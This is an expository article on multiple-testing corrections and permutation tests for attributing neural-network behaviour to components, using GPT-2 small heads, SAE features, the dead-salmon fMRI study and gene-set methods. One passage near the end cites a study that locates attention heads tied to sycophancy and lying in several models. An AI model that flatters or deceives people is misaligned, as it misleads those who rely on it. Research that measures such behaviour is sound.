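# Multiple testing and group selection for attributing behaviour to groups of neural network components

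## Why testing many components at once produces false findings

Multiple testing means running many statistical tests in one investigation. Each test carries a small risk of a false alarm, and these risks add up, so an investigator who runs enough tests will find an apparent effect even if none exists. Geneticists and brain researchers, who routinely test thousands of variables, have faced this problem for decades. It now also arises in interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts. Researchers typically choose a behaviour, measure hundreds or tens of thousands of parts, and report the ones associated with it. Statisticians mainly address the problem by demanding stronger evidence as the number of tests grows, or by testing or selecting parts in groups. Grouping lowers the number of tests and can also detect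 effects that no single part shows clearly.

### The parts of GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, a language model from OpenAI with 124 million parameters, is a convenient example because researchers have studied its internals so often. It receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it holds 768 numbers, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

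GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each layer adds to the stream twice. First, 12 attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's. Each head works in a space of 64 dimensions, independently of the others in its layer, and the model has 144 heads in all. Then a block of neurons adds its output, with each neuron computing a single number from a weighted sum of the stream's values. Such blocks typically have four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, which gives GPT-2 small 3,072 neurons per layer and 36,864 in all.

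Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and many researchers therefore prefer SAE features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer vector z with few non-zero entries, and its decoder rebuilds x from z as well as it can. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained on GPT-2 small among other models,

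z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre)),  x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre,

where TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of z is one SAE feature. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of such features, lists 32,768 for one SAE on the attention output of one layer of GPT-2 small. Neurons, heads and SAE features all count as components, meaning parts of a network that a researcher can measure or alter separately.

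Researchers mostly alter a component by ablation, which means replacing its output and seeing how the behaviour changes. The replacement can be zero, a mean, or the value from another input. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied indirect object identification (IOI), a task using sentences that name two people, say Mary and John, and break off just as John hands something to somebody. The right next word is "Mary". They found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a component's average output as a kind of constant. Instead, they replaced each head's output with its mean over sentences with three unrelated names. An ablated head then still supplied the grammatical information common to such sentences but no longer signalled that a name had occurred twice.

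### One test on one head

Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain head has to do with repeated names. She runs 64 prompts in which a name recurs and 64 in which none does, and records one number for each prompt, say how strongly the head attends to the first name. Her null hypothesis, the statement of no effect that the test tries to reject, is that the two kinds of prompt have the same mean. A common statistic for this is Welch's t,

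t = (x̄_A − x̄_B) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B),

the difference between the two sample means divided by its estimated standard error. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a t at least as far from zero as the one she got. If she rejects whenever p is at most 0.05, she will reject a true null hypothesis one time in twenty. (A p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true, a common misreading.) The network itself contributes no randomness here, since the same prompt always gives the same activation. All the chance lies in which prompts she happened to draw, and her conclusion covers only the population of prompts that she drew from.

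Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false. It grows with the size of the effect and the number of prompts, and it falls as the threshold gets stricter. If the two means lie half a standard deviation apart, 64 prompts of each kind give a power of about 80% at the 0.05 threshold. At a threshold 144 times stricter, power drops to about 20%. Any protection against false alarms therefore either lowers power or requires more prompts.

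### From one test to thousands

Suppose she now tests all 144 heads at 0.05, and none of them has anything to do with repeated names. She should expect 144 × 0.05 = 7.2 false findings. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^144, or 0.9994. For the 32,768 features of the SAE, she should expect about 1,638 false findings. Enkhbayar (2025) writes in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* that a researcher who looks for sentiment among 32,000 features may find hundreds that seem to correlate with it, and that most of them may be false.

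The chance of at least one false finding depends on whether the tests are independent, but the average number of false findings does not. If all 144 heads were exact copies of one another, the chance of any false finding would be only 0.05, but all 144 heads would then be false findings together, so the average would still be 7.2. Real heads are somewhere between independent and identical, so their false findings tend to occur in clusters, which are easily mistaken for mechanisms.

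Usually some null hypotheses are true and some are false. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) sorts the outcomes of m tests as follows.

| | Not rejected | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis true | U | V | m₀ |
| Null hypothesis false | T | S | m − m₀ |
| Total | m − R | R | m |

The researcher sees only m and R. V, the number of false findings, stays hidden from her, as do U, T and S, so a method can promise something only about V's behaviour over many repetitions of the study. The two usual promises are

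FWER = P(V ≥ 1),  FDR = E(V/R), with V/R = 0 when R = 0.

The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false rejection. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false rejections among all rejections, where the share is set to 0 if the number of rejections, R, is 0. Benjamini and Hochberg considered averaging only over studies with at least one rejection, but if every null hypothesis is true, every rejection is false, so that average would always be 1 and no method could lower it.

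When every null hypothesis is true, the FDR equals the FWER. Otherwise it is at most as large and often far smaller, so a method that controls the FWER also controls the FDR, but not vice versa. If a list of 20 heads contains one false entry on average, its FDR is near 5%, but the chance of at least one false entry may well exceed one half. That is unacceptable if one wrong head would ruin the conclusion. Benjamini and Hochberg argue for controlling the FDR in a first screen whose candidates all go on to a second experiment, because what matters there is the share of false leads that the second experiment has to weed out.

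An uncorrected threshold of 0.05 does badly by either standard. If 10 of the 144 heads really differ and the test has 80% power for each, the researcher expects 8 true findings and 134 × 0.05 = 6.7 false ones, so nearly half her list is wrong. With 100 real features among 32,768, and the same threshold and power, she expects 80 true findings and about 1,633 false ones. The share of false findings is higher in the second case because a smaller proportion of the effects are real, and she does not know that proportion.

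Both rates are defined over a family, the full set of tests that the guarantee covers, and Benjamini and Hochberg assume that the researcher knows this set in advance. Someone who screens all 144 heads with three measures and writes up the best result has run 432 tests, even if the write-up mentions only a few of them.

### The dead salmon

The standard warning comes from brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon into an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. A standard analysis then compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest in each of 8,064 voxels (small cubes of the scanned volume). At p < 0.001, with a minimum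 cluster of three voxels, 16 voxels were significant, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. When the team controlled the FWER or the FDR, no voxels were significant, even at a lenient level of 0.25.

The threshold of 0.001 was fifty times stricter than the customary 0.05, but it still did not prevent false positives. Chance alone would produce about 8 in 8,064 tests. The salmon's 16 are not very surprising, because the team had smoothed the images, which makes neighbouring voxels correlated, and had not corrected for the dependence of each scan on the one before.

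In the journal article that followed under the same title, Bennett and colleagues also counted how often studies in their field made the correction. Of the 260 relevant fMRI studies that *NeuroImage* published in 2008, 193 (74%) did so, as did 9 of 42 at one conference poster session. The software already offered the methods, and Bennett and colleagues guessed that investigators did not want to lose statistical power. The study later won an Ig Nobel prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about corrections in fMRI.

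*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the warning to neural networks by reporting uncorrected correlations between sentiment and the activations of a BERT language model with random weights. The paper treats this as the easy case, since correcting for multiple comparisons removes the correlations. A harder case arises when several components can each produce the behaviour on their own. A single component may then be the wrong unit to test.

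### Why test groups

Suppose the 12 heads of one layer each differ between the two kinds of prompt by 0.2 standard deviations, all in the same direction. With 64 prompts of each kind, a test of a single head has a power of about 20% at a threshold of 0.05, and under 1% at the stricter threshold for 144 tests. A researcher who tests all 144 heads separately will therefore most likely find nothing. But if the heads' noise is independent, the average of the 12 heads differs by 0.2 × √12, or 0.69, of its own standard deviation, and a single test of that average at 0.05 has a power of about 97%. Testing the average of each of the 12 layers requires a threshold only 12 times stricter, at which the power is still around 85%.

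The gain from testing the average depends on conditions that real heads may not meet. If the heads' noise has a correlation of 0.5, the power of the test falls from 97% to about a third. If half the heads respond upwards and half downwards, their effects cancel out in the average, and detecting them requires a statistic that ignores sign, such as a sum of squares. If only one of the twelve heads has an effect, averaging it with the other eleven dilutes that effect.

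Near-duplicates are a second reason. In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues had identified three Name Mover Heads that copy the correct name to the output. When they ablated all three at once, the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong name, fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They selected eight of these other heads and called them Backup Name Movers. Someone who ablated heads one at a time could have concluded that the Name Movers hardly mattered. Even ablating a natural-looking group was not enough here, because the group left out the backups. Regression has a similar problem. If two features are almost copies, neither adds much to a prediction that already includes the other, so both can look useless even when the pair is essential.

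Groups can come from the architecture (all heads of a layer) or from a prior hypothesis, such as the seven functional classes into which Wang and colleagues sort the 26 heads of their circuit, the subgraph of the network that they hold responsible for the task. Researchers can also use a clustering algorithm to group components that behave alike. For the statistics to be valid, the group's members must be chosen without the data used to test the group. Bennett and colleagues distinguish the "non-independence error" of reusing that data from multiple testing. If an analyst picks voxels because they correlate highly with something and then reports that correlation from the same data, noise inflates the reported correlation, even if she corrected for multiple testing when picking the voxels.

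### Three questions about a group

"This group is involved in the behaviour" can mean at least three things. The weakest claim is that at least one member of the group has an effect, and the corresponding null hypothesis is that none does. Large groups pass this test easily. If the two kinds of prompt differ in length or vocabulary, activations may differ nearly everywhere in the network, so almost any handful of heads will pass.

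The stronger claim that a group is more involved than other groups requires a comparison. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) makes one for a set of heads whose replacement improved a model's answers. It compares the selected heads with 200 control sets of equal size, built from other heads in the same layers with similar values on six measured properties, and applies the same intervention to every set on the same held-out prompts. In the 160-million-parameter model, the selected set's results differed clearly from those of the controls. If the controls had produced similar improvements, the original improvement would still have been real, but it would not have supported the stronger claim.

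Rejecting the null hypothesis for a whole group does not show that any particular member matters. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) screened three models on five kinds of computation and a factual control. In 13 of the 18 combinations, it found a set of five heads whose ablation selectively damaged the target behaviour. The paper then ablated subsets of these heads. For mathematics prompts in a Qwen model, one head accounted for most of the damage, while for digits in a Llama model the damage came from the five heads in aggregate. A rejection for the whole set would look the same in both cases.

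### Measuring activations and measuring ablations

Each of these claims can concern activations or ablations. An activation measure compares a component's values between kinds of prompt, or between the model's successes and failures. An ablation measure shows how the model's output changes when the component's contribution is removed. The two kinds of test have different null hypotheses, and a component can fail one while passing the other by a wide margin.

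In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts, of which it failed 61, and compared failures with successes on each of 24,576 SAE features. By chance alone, about 1,229 features would have had p-values below 0.05. After a strict FWER correction, 146 remained significant. The strongest, feature 17,491, was on average 56 times as active on failures as on successes, a difference of 2.93 standard deviations. It was labelled as a feature for cryptographic keys, but it fired almost only on the 45 prompts in which somebody hands over "the keys", and the model failed 42 of them.

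The association was real, and a homonym that derails the model was a tempting explanation. But when Moghadasi and Ghaderi ablated the feature on those 45 prompts, accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. It should have risen if the feature had caused the failures. When they repeated the audit with five random seeds for the prompts, the failures on "the keys" persisted, but feature 17,491 ranked first in only one run. The ten leading features in the original run all differed by 2.66 to 2.93 standard deviations, which suggests, but does not prove, that many features mark the same prompts and that chance decides which one leads.

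A similar limit appears in *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026), which measured attention in all 144 heads of GPT-2 small to find heads that detect whether a token has occurred before. Four heads attended to the earlier occurrence more than 30 times as strongly as to a baseline, and the other 140 had ratios of 1 or less. A gap that large would survive any correction for 144 tests, but after further controls *The Anxiety of Influence* reclassified one of the four as a head that attends to prefixes in general.

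Ablation is closer to what most people mean by "responsible for", but it has the same multiple testing problem. Ablating 144 heads one at a time on a finite sample of prompts is also 144 tests, and researchers who use ablation have been slower to account for this. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* corrects for multiple testing within each family of its newer experiments, but its older results on transferring head outputs between prompts are point estimates with matched controls, without full intervals or correction.

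## Permutation tests for single components and for groups

A correction for 144 or 32,768 tests compares p-values with very small thresholds, so small p-values must be accurate. Welch's t-test gives only approximate p-values, which rely on the sample means being nearly normally distributed. That assumption is less reliable for SAE features, because a typical feature is zero on most prompts and large on a few. A permutation test doesn't need the assumption. The researcher rearranges the data in ways that would not change their distribution if the null hypothesis were true, and counts how often the rearranged data give a result at least as extreme as the real one.

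### The procedure

1. Choose a statistic T, say the absolute difference between a head's mean values on the two kinds of prompt, and compute it on the real data.
2. Shuffle the labels ("repeated name" or "no repeated name") among the prompts, leaving the measured values where they are.
3. Recompute T with the shuffled labels.
4. Do this B times, and let b be the number of shuffles in which T is at least as large as the real value.
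5. Report p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

With very few prompts, a researcher can list every arrangement of the labels instead of drawing shuffles at random. Suppose a neuron's activations are 2.1, 1.7 and 0.9 on three prompts with a repeated name, and 1.1, 0.4 and 0.2 on three prompts without one. The means differ by 1.0. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six prompts carry the label "repeated name". Besides the real arrangement, only labelling 2.1, 1.7 and 1.1 as "repeated name" gives a difference of at least 1.0 in the same direction. Swapping the labels in these two arrangements gives two equally large differences in the other direction. So 4 of the 20 arrangements, including the real one, are at least as extreme as the real one, and p = 0.20. Even the most extreme data would give p = 2/20 = 0.10, so this two-sided test can't reach significance at 0.05 with three prompts of each kind.

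For 64 prompts of each kind there are about 2.4 × 10³⁷ arrangements, so she has to draw a random sample of them. The 1 in the formula then counts the real labelling. If the null hypothesis is true, the real labelling is one more random labelling, so the real T is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 values. Therefore p is 0.05 or less no more than 5% of the time.

Many geneticists have instead reported b/B as an estimate of the p-value. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this is dangerous because b/B equals exactly zero with probability 1/(B + 1) when the null hypothesis is true. With 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes will have a p-value of zero even if no gene has any effect, and no correction for multiple testing can remove them. The same mistake with 32,768 SAE features would produce about 33 such false findings.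 *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the proofs behind the formula. Random draws can repeat an arrangement, which makes the formula's p-values slightly too large, but this matters only for tiny samples. In one of Phipson and Smyth's examples, with five observations per group and 100 shuffles, the formula gives 0.0099 and the exact value is 0.0080.

The formula also means that p can never be smaller than 1/(B + 1). The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. For 144 heads the threshold is about 0.00035, which requires at least 2,879 shuffles. For 32,768 features it requires at least 655,359. With these minimums, a single shuffle that matches the real result disqualifies a component, so a careful researcher uses several times as many. She doesn't have to run the network again, because she only relabels stored activations. For a difference in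 means, 655,359 shuffles of 128 prompts and 32,768 features take about 2.7 trillion multiplications, which a graphics processor can do quickly. The number of prompts also limits how small p can be, because it determines how many arrangements exist. She needs at least 8 prompts of each kind for the 144 heads and 12 of each kind for the features.

### What may be shuffled

Permutation tests rest on exchangeability, which means that rearranging the data leaves its joint distribution unchanged. Labels are exchangeable between prompts if the prompts are independent draws and, under the null hypothesis, both kinds have the same distribution, not just the same mean. For example, 16 prompts of one kind might have the same true mean as 112 prompts of the other kind but twice the standard deviation. Shuffling moves many of the noisy values into the larger group, where each affects the mean less, so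 the test at the 0.05 level rejects about 23% of the time. Using Welch's t as the statistic T largely solves this, because it divides the difference in means by a standard error that allows for unequal spreads.

Matched pairs need a different rearrangement. If a researcher writes each prompt in two versions that differ only in whether the name recurs, she may exchange labels only within a pair, by randomly flipping the sign of that pair's difference. Ablation data have the same form, with one output from the intact network and one from the ablated network for each prompt. Sign flips require symmetric errors, which Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014) treat as an alternative to exchangeable errors in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*. If ablating a head helps a little on most prompts and hurts badly on a few, the differences are not symmetric around zero even when they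 average zero, and the p-value is only approximate. With n pairs there are 2ⁿ sign patterns, which limits how small the p-value can be, so the test needs at least 13 pairs for the 144 heads and 21 for the 32,768 features.

Dependence between observations further restricts which shuffles are valid. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, list paired tests, repeated measurements and studies of relatives as cases where free shuffling would break the dependence, so they use only rearrangements that preserve it. The same applies to tokens from one document and prompts from one template. If every token in a document has the same label, as when a researcher compares legal texts with news, she must shuffle the labels of whole documents. If each template yields prompts with both labels, she may shuffle labels within each template but not across templates.

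Ignoring this rule can produce far too many false positives. Suppose a study has 20 documents of 100 tokens, ten of each kind, and a neuron whose values on any two tokens of the same document have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the difference between the two means is then 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times what it would be with independent tokens, so the standard deviation is 3.3 times as large. Shuffling tokens freely destroys the correlation, so the shuffled differences are too small and the real one looks unusually large. A test at 0.05 would reject a true null hypothesis about 55% of the time. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises the rate to about 16%. Shuffling whole documents is valid, but there are only 184,756 ways to split 20 documents evenly, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.00001. That is small enough to survive a correction for testing 144 heads but not 32,768 features,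 even though the study has 2,000 tokens.

Some natural-looking shuffles have no such justification. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) tests whether a head attends unusually strongly to a prefix by shuffling the head's attention weights over the token positions of one input. It excludes the first token, which tends to attract attention regardless of content, and the attending token's attention to itself. But attention also depends on distance and punctuation, so the remaining positions are hardly exchangeable either. The paper uses the resulting p-values, with a threshold of 0.01 per head, only to rank layers for steering, and a ranking can be useful without a guarantee about error rates.

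### A test on some 32,000 SAE features

Researchers have begun to run label permutations on whole dictionaries of features. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied the narrow vocabulary that small chat models use when asked open questions, such as what fascinates them. They gave the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 20 such questions and 20 practical requests, such as for a soup recipe, and drew 100 answers to each. They averaged each feature's activation over each answer. One group contained the 1,633 answers to open questions that used words like "consciousness" or "reality", and the other contained 1,994 answers to the practical requests.

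Their statistic was the largest difference in mean activation between the two groups for any feature. Comparing the largest real difference with the largest difference in each shuffle corrects for the number of features, so 200 shuffles were enough. The largest difference averaged 1.43 over the shuffles, with 95% of the values between 0.60 and 3.34. The largest real difference was 31.55, which no shuffle reached, so p = 1/201, or just under 0.005.

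Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used raw differences because, when they divided the differences by their spread across features, the largest value was higher under random labels than under the real ones. This happened because random labels shrink the spread as well as the differences. A permutation test with the scaled statistic would still be valid, but it would have almost no power.

The shuffles moved single answers, although 100 answers share each prompt. If a feature had an activation of 40 on answers about tomato soup and 0 on all others, shuffling single answers would spread the soup answers almost evenly over the groups, and the difference would nearly vanish. Shuffling whole prompts would keep the soup answers together and give a difference of about 2 every time. Shuffling prompts would therefore give larger chance differences than 1.43. The observed difference of 31.55 would probably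 still stand out, but the p-value as computed is too small. For other results in the same work, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen resampled whole prompts, and the interval for one rate of 8.3% widened from 4.3–15.6% to 0–20.8%. The null hypothesis was also easy to reject, since it would be strange if no feature distinguished talk of consciousness from recipes.

### Statistics for a group

A permutation test works with any statistic, so testing a group only requires a single number that summarises its members. Let t₁, …, t_k be the Welch statistics of the k components in the group. Three common summaries are

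mean: |t₁ + … + t_k| / k,  sum of squares: t₁² + … + t_k²,  maximum: max |t_j|.

They are sensitive to different patterns of effects. The table gives the approximate power of each at a threshold of 0.05, for a group of 12 heads with independent noise and 64 prompts of each kind. Effects are in standard deviations.

| Effects in the group | Mean | Sum of squares | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 heads up by 0.2 | 97% | 74% | 40% |
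| Six heads up by 0.2, six down by 0.2 | 5% | 74% | 40% |
| One head up by 0.69, eleven unaffected | 20% | 74% | 86% |

The mean works best when the members respond in the same direction, and the maximum when one member accounts for nearly all of the effect. The sum of squares works best when the directions are mixed and comes second in the other two cases, so it is a sensible choice for a researcher who doesn't know what pattern to expect. She must either choose a statistic before looking at the results or use the smallest of the three p-values as her statistic and recompute this minimum in every shuffle.

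Each shuffle must apply to all members of the group at once. In a table with one row per prompt and one column per head, the analyst shuffles the labels attached to the rows and leaves every row intact. This preserves any correlation between the heads, so the p-value accounts for it without a separate estimate. The textbook threshold for a sum of 12 squares, however, assumes independence. If the heads' noise has a correlation of 0.5, a test using that threshold rejects a true null hypothesis about one time in eight instead of one time in twenty.

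### Self-contained and competitive tests

Geneticists have argued at length about which null hypothesis to test for a group. *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets* (Goeman and Bühlmann, 2007) distinguishes two. The self-contained null hypothesis is that no gene in the set is differentially expressed. A gene is differentially expressed if its activity differs between, say, patients and healthy people. The competitive null hypothesis is that genes in the set are differentially expressed at most as often as genes outside it. Shuffling prompt labels and recomputing one of the three statistics above gives a self-contained test.

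Self-contained tests generally have more power, as Goeman and Bühlmann argue and as *On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment analysis* reports from later comparisons. They also give the same result as ordinary tests when the group has only one member. Their drawback is that almost every group may pass when effects are widespread.

The usual competitive test starts from a list of significant components. Suppose 20 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads are significant, and 5 of those 20 are in one layer of 12 heads, compared with 1.7 expected by chance. If every set of 12 heads were equally likely to be the group, the group would contain 5 or more significant heads with probability 0.013. This calculation is equivalent to shuffling the identities of the heads while keeping the prompts fixed. It therefore treats the heads as 144 independent draws, although heads in one layer read the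 same residual stream and may well be significant together or not at all.

Goeman and Bühlmann simulated the consequences using expression data for 10,000 genes in 100 sets and 20 subjects, with no real differences. When genes were independent, the test rejected slightly fewer sets than the threshold allows. With a correlation of 0.5 between genes in the same set, it rejected 12% of the sets at a threshold of 0.05 and 4.9% at a threshold of 0.001. At a threshold of one in a million it rejected 1.8%, which is 18,000 times too many. Relative to the threshold, the excess is largest at the strict thresholds needed to correct for many tests.

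Even if the components were independent, the p-value would be about the wrong kind of repetition. Shuffling genes shows what to expect from measuring new genes in the same subjects, but biologists want to know what to expect in new subjects. The mismatch is greater for GPT-2 small, because its 144 heads are not a sample from a larger set. A researcher could even get a small p-value from a single prompt, because the test uses the number of heads as its sample size.

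Gene set enrichment analysis (GSEA), a popular method whose standard version dates from 2005, combines the two approaches. It ranks all genes by their association with the outcome, then goes down the list, adding to a running total at each member of the set and subtracting from it at each non-member. The statistic is the total's greatest distance from zero, which is large when the members are concentrated at one end of the list. To get a p-value, the researcher shuffles the subjects' labels, which preserves the correlations between genes. But the shuffling simulates the case where no gene, inside or outside the set, is associated with the outcome. Goeman and Bühlmann conclude that the error rate is guaranteed only in that case and is unclear for the competitive null hypothesis in general. They also suspect that this mismatch explains GSEA's sometimes low power.

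Interpretability researchers also shuffle component identities. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) ranks attention heads by their importance for sycophancy and for lying, and counts how many heads are near the top of both lists. In a Gemma model with 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 coincided, where chance would give about one. Important heads might cluster in the same layers for both behaviours, so the test shuffles head identities only within layers. In all eight models tested, none of 10,000 shuffles matched the real overlap. Shuffling within layers removes one source of dependence, but heads in the same layer can still be near-duplicates, so the p-value of less than 0.0001 is less exact than it looks. But a few duplicates could not explain an overlap of 13 in 15. The test also does not show whether the shared heads are specific to sycophancy and lying or matter for almost any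 task.

### Control tasks for probes

A probe is a simple model that a researcher trains to predict a label, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If the researcher shuffles the labels token by token and retrains the probe, its accuracy on new text falls to about what always guessing the most common label would achieve. Almost any probe trained on the real labels beats that, so the test shows only that the activations carry some information about the labels. The probe might have learned to identify each word from the activations and map it to its usual part of speech, even if the network doesn't represent parts of speech at all.

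In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a comparison that addresses this possibility. They assign each word type a fixed random label, so every occurrence of "walk" has the same label in the training and test text. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising each word's label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

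They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 part-of-speech tags. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its accuracy on the real task was slightly higher than the linear probe's, but it could have achieved most of that accuracy by memorising words. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points.

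In the terms used above, all occurrences of a word form a block, and the control task gives the whole block one label. Selectivity is not a p-value and has no threshold for significance. Repeating the random assignment many times would yield a null distribution, but even a probe that relied on word identity alone might score above it, because similar words tend to share their real tags but share random ones only by chance.

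Control tasks are still used, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), but have drawn two objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that they remove ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in a control task, so the best possible model for the control task simply memorises each word's tag, and the task hardly resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that control accuracy reflects the probe alone. When it replaced the trained network with a random one, control accuracy dropped substantially for every probing method it tried. Consistent with this, Hewitt and Liang found that the same linear probe was more selective on ELMo's second layer (31.4) than on the first, and they suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer.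 High selectivity can therefore occur because the activations make word identity hard to read, as well as because the probe is too simple to memorise each word's tag.

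## Controlling the chance of any false finding

A researcher with a valid p-value for each of 144 heads has to decide which heads to report. If reporting one head wrongly would invalidate her conclusion, she needs a rule that keeps the family-wise error rate (FWER), the chance of even one false rejection, at 5% or below.

### Bonferroni and Holm

Bonferroni's rule rejects a null hypothesis if its p-value is at most α/m, where α is the error rate she tolerates and m is the number of tests. It rests on the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. If m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true,

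FWER = P(some true null hypothesis has p ≤ α/m) ≤ m₀ × α/m ≤ α.

The derivation doesn't assume independence, so the rule works for heads that read the same residual stream, and equally for neurons, SAE features or the edges of a circuit. Suppose a screen of ten heads gives these p-values:

0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019, 0.030, 0.041, 0.10, 0.27, 0.50, 0.80.

Six are below 0.05, but Bonferroni's threshold is 0.005, so she can report only the first head.

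Holm's step-down rule compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next smallest with α/(m − 1), and so on, loosening the threshold at each step and stopping at the first p-value that exceeds it. Here 0.001 is below 0.05/10 = 0.005, but 0.008 is above 0.05/9 ≈ 0.0056, so Holm's rule also rejects one null hypothesis.

Holm's rule rejects at least as many hypotheses as Bonferroni's, and it needs no extra assumptions to keep the chance of any false rejection at or below α. When it first rejects a true null hypothesis, all m₀ true null hypotheses are still on the list, so the threshold is at most α/m₀. By the union bound, the chance that any of them has a p-value that small is at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α. The gain over Bonferroni's rule is slight when few effects are real. Even if a researcher had already rejected the null hypotheses for all 26 heads of the IOI circuit, the threshold for the next of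 the 144 heads would have risen only from 0.00035 to 0.00042.

When tests are independent, Bonferroni's rule is only slightly stricter than necessary. With 144 true null hypotheses and a target of 5%, the FWER is 4.9%. If the 144 heads were exact copies of one another, the FWER would be only 0.035%, and the threshold would be far stricter than necessary.

### The maximum-statistic method

Westfall and Young's permutation method adapts the threshold to the correlations in the data.

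1. Compute a statistic, such as the absolute value of Welch's t, for every head.
2. Shuffle the labels among the prompts, keeping each prompt's 144 values together, and recompute all 144 statistics. Record only the largest.
3. Repeat this B times, which gives B maxima.
4. For each head, count the maxima that are at least as large as the head's real statistic. If there are b of them, the head's adjusted p-value is (1 + b)/(B + 1).
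5. Report the heads whose adjusted p-value is at most 0.05.

If no head has an effect, the researcher makes a false finding only when the largest real statistic is among the top 5% of maxima from the shuffled data, which happens at most 5% of the time. The adjusted p-values need no further correction, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen needed only 200 shuffles for about 32,000 SAE features. A step-down version removes the heads already found significant and recomputes the maxima over the rest.

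The method is more powerful than Bonferroni's when heads are correlated. Suppose the 144 heads were 12 sets of 12 exact copies. Copies have the same statistic in every shuffle, so they don't change the maximum, and the method would in effect correct for 12 tests. The threshold for a single p-value would be about 0.0043 instead of 0.00035. For a head whose means differ by half a standard deviation, with 64 prompts of each kind, power would rise from about 20% to about 47%. If the ten heads above were correlated strongly enough to behave like three independent tests, the threshold would be about 0.017, and she could report three of them. She can't tell whether they are from the ten p-values alone, because the method needs the values for each prompt.

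Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011), in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*, compared the procedure with Holm's rule in simulations with 100 to 10,000 tests, of which ten had real effects. Its power was 20% to 250% higher, with the largest gains for many tests and high correlations. The step-down version hardly differed from the simple one. They also proved that, as the number of tests grows, no other method with a single threshold can do better while controlling the FWER. The proof assumes that the tests fall into many small independent blocks and that few effects are real. GPT-2 small's 12 layers of 12 heads fit the block assumption poorly, because the layers are not independent and their size is not small relative to their number. The FWER guarantee doesn't depend on these assumptions.

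It does depend on how the unaffected heads behave when other heads have real effects. The usual condition is subset pivotality, which requires the p-values for any set of true null hypotheses to have the same joint distribution whether or not the other null hypotheses are true. Meinshausen and colleagues' examples satisfy this condition because each p-value depends only on the labels and on one variable's own values. A comparison of each head's activations between two kinds of prompt satisfies it for the same reason, provided that the unaffected heads have the same joint distribution on both kinds.

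The condition fails if she instead tests pairs of heads for correlation. Suppose head A is uncorrelated with heads B and C. The estimated A–B and A–C correlations tend to be high or low together only if B and C are correlated. The joint distribution of the test results for two true null hypotheses therefore depends on whether a third, that B and C are uncorrelated, is also true.

She should also put the components on a common scale. With raw differences in means, a few SAE features with large activations can determine every maximum, leaving weaker features little chance of being detected. Dividing each difference by its standard error helps. Meinshausen and colleagues use each component's p-value and record the smallest in every shuffle, which treats the components more equally but requires more shuffles.

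### Cluster-based permutation tests

Brain signals at nearby places and times tend to rise and fall together, so a real effect usually spans several adjacent measurements. Cluster-based tests use this pattern to gain power. Nichols and Holmes (2002), in *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging*, provided a tutorial and software for permutation tests in brain imaging. Maris and Oostenveld (2007), in *Nonparametric statistical testing of EEG- and MEG-data*, explained cluster tests for recordings of the brain's electric and magnetic fields. In their example, a person heard sentences whose last word either fitted or made no sense. One sensor alone recorded 600 time points, so the Bonferroni threshold would be about 0.00008.

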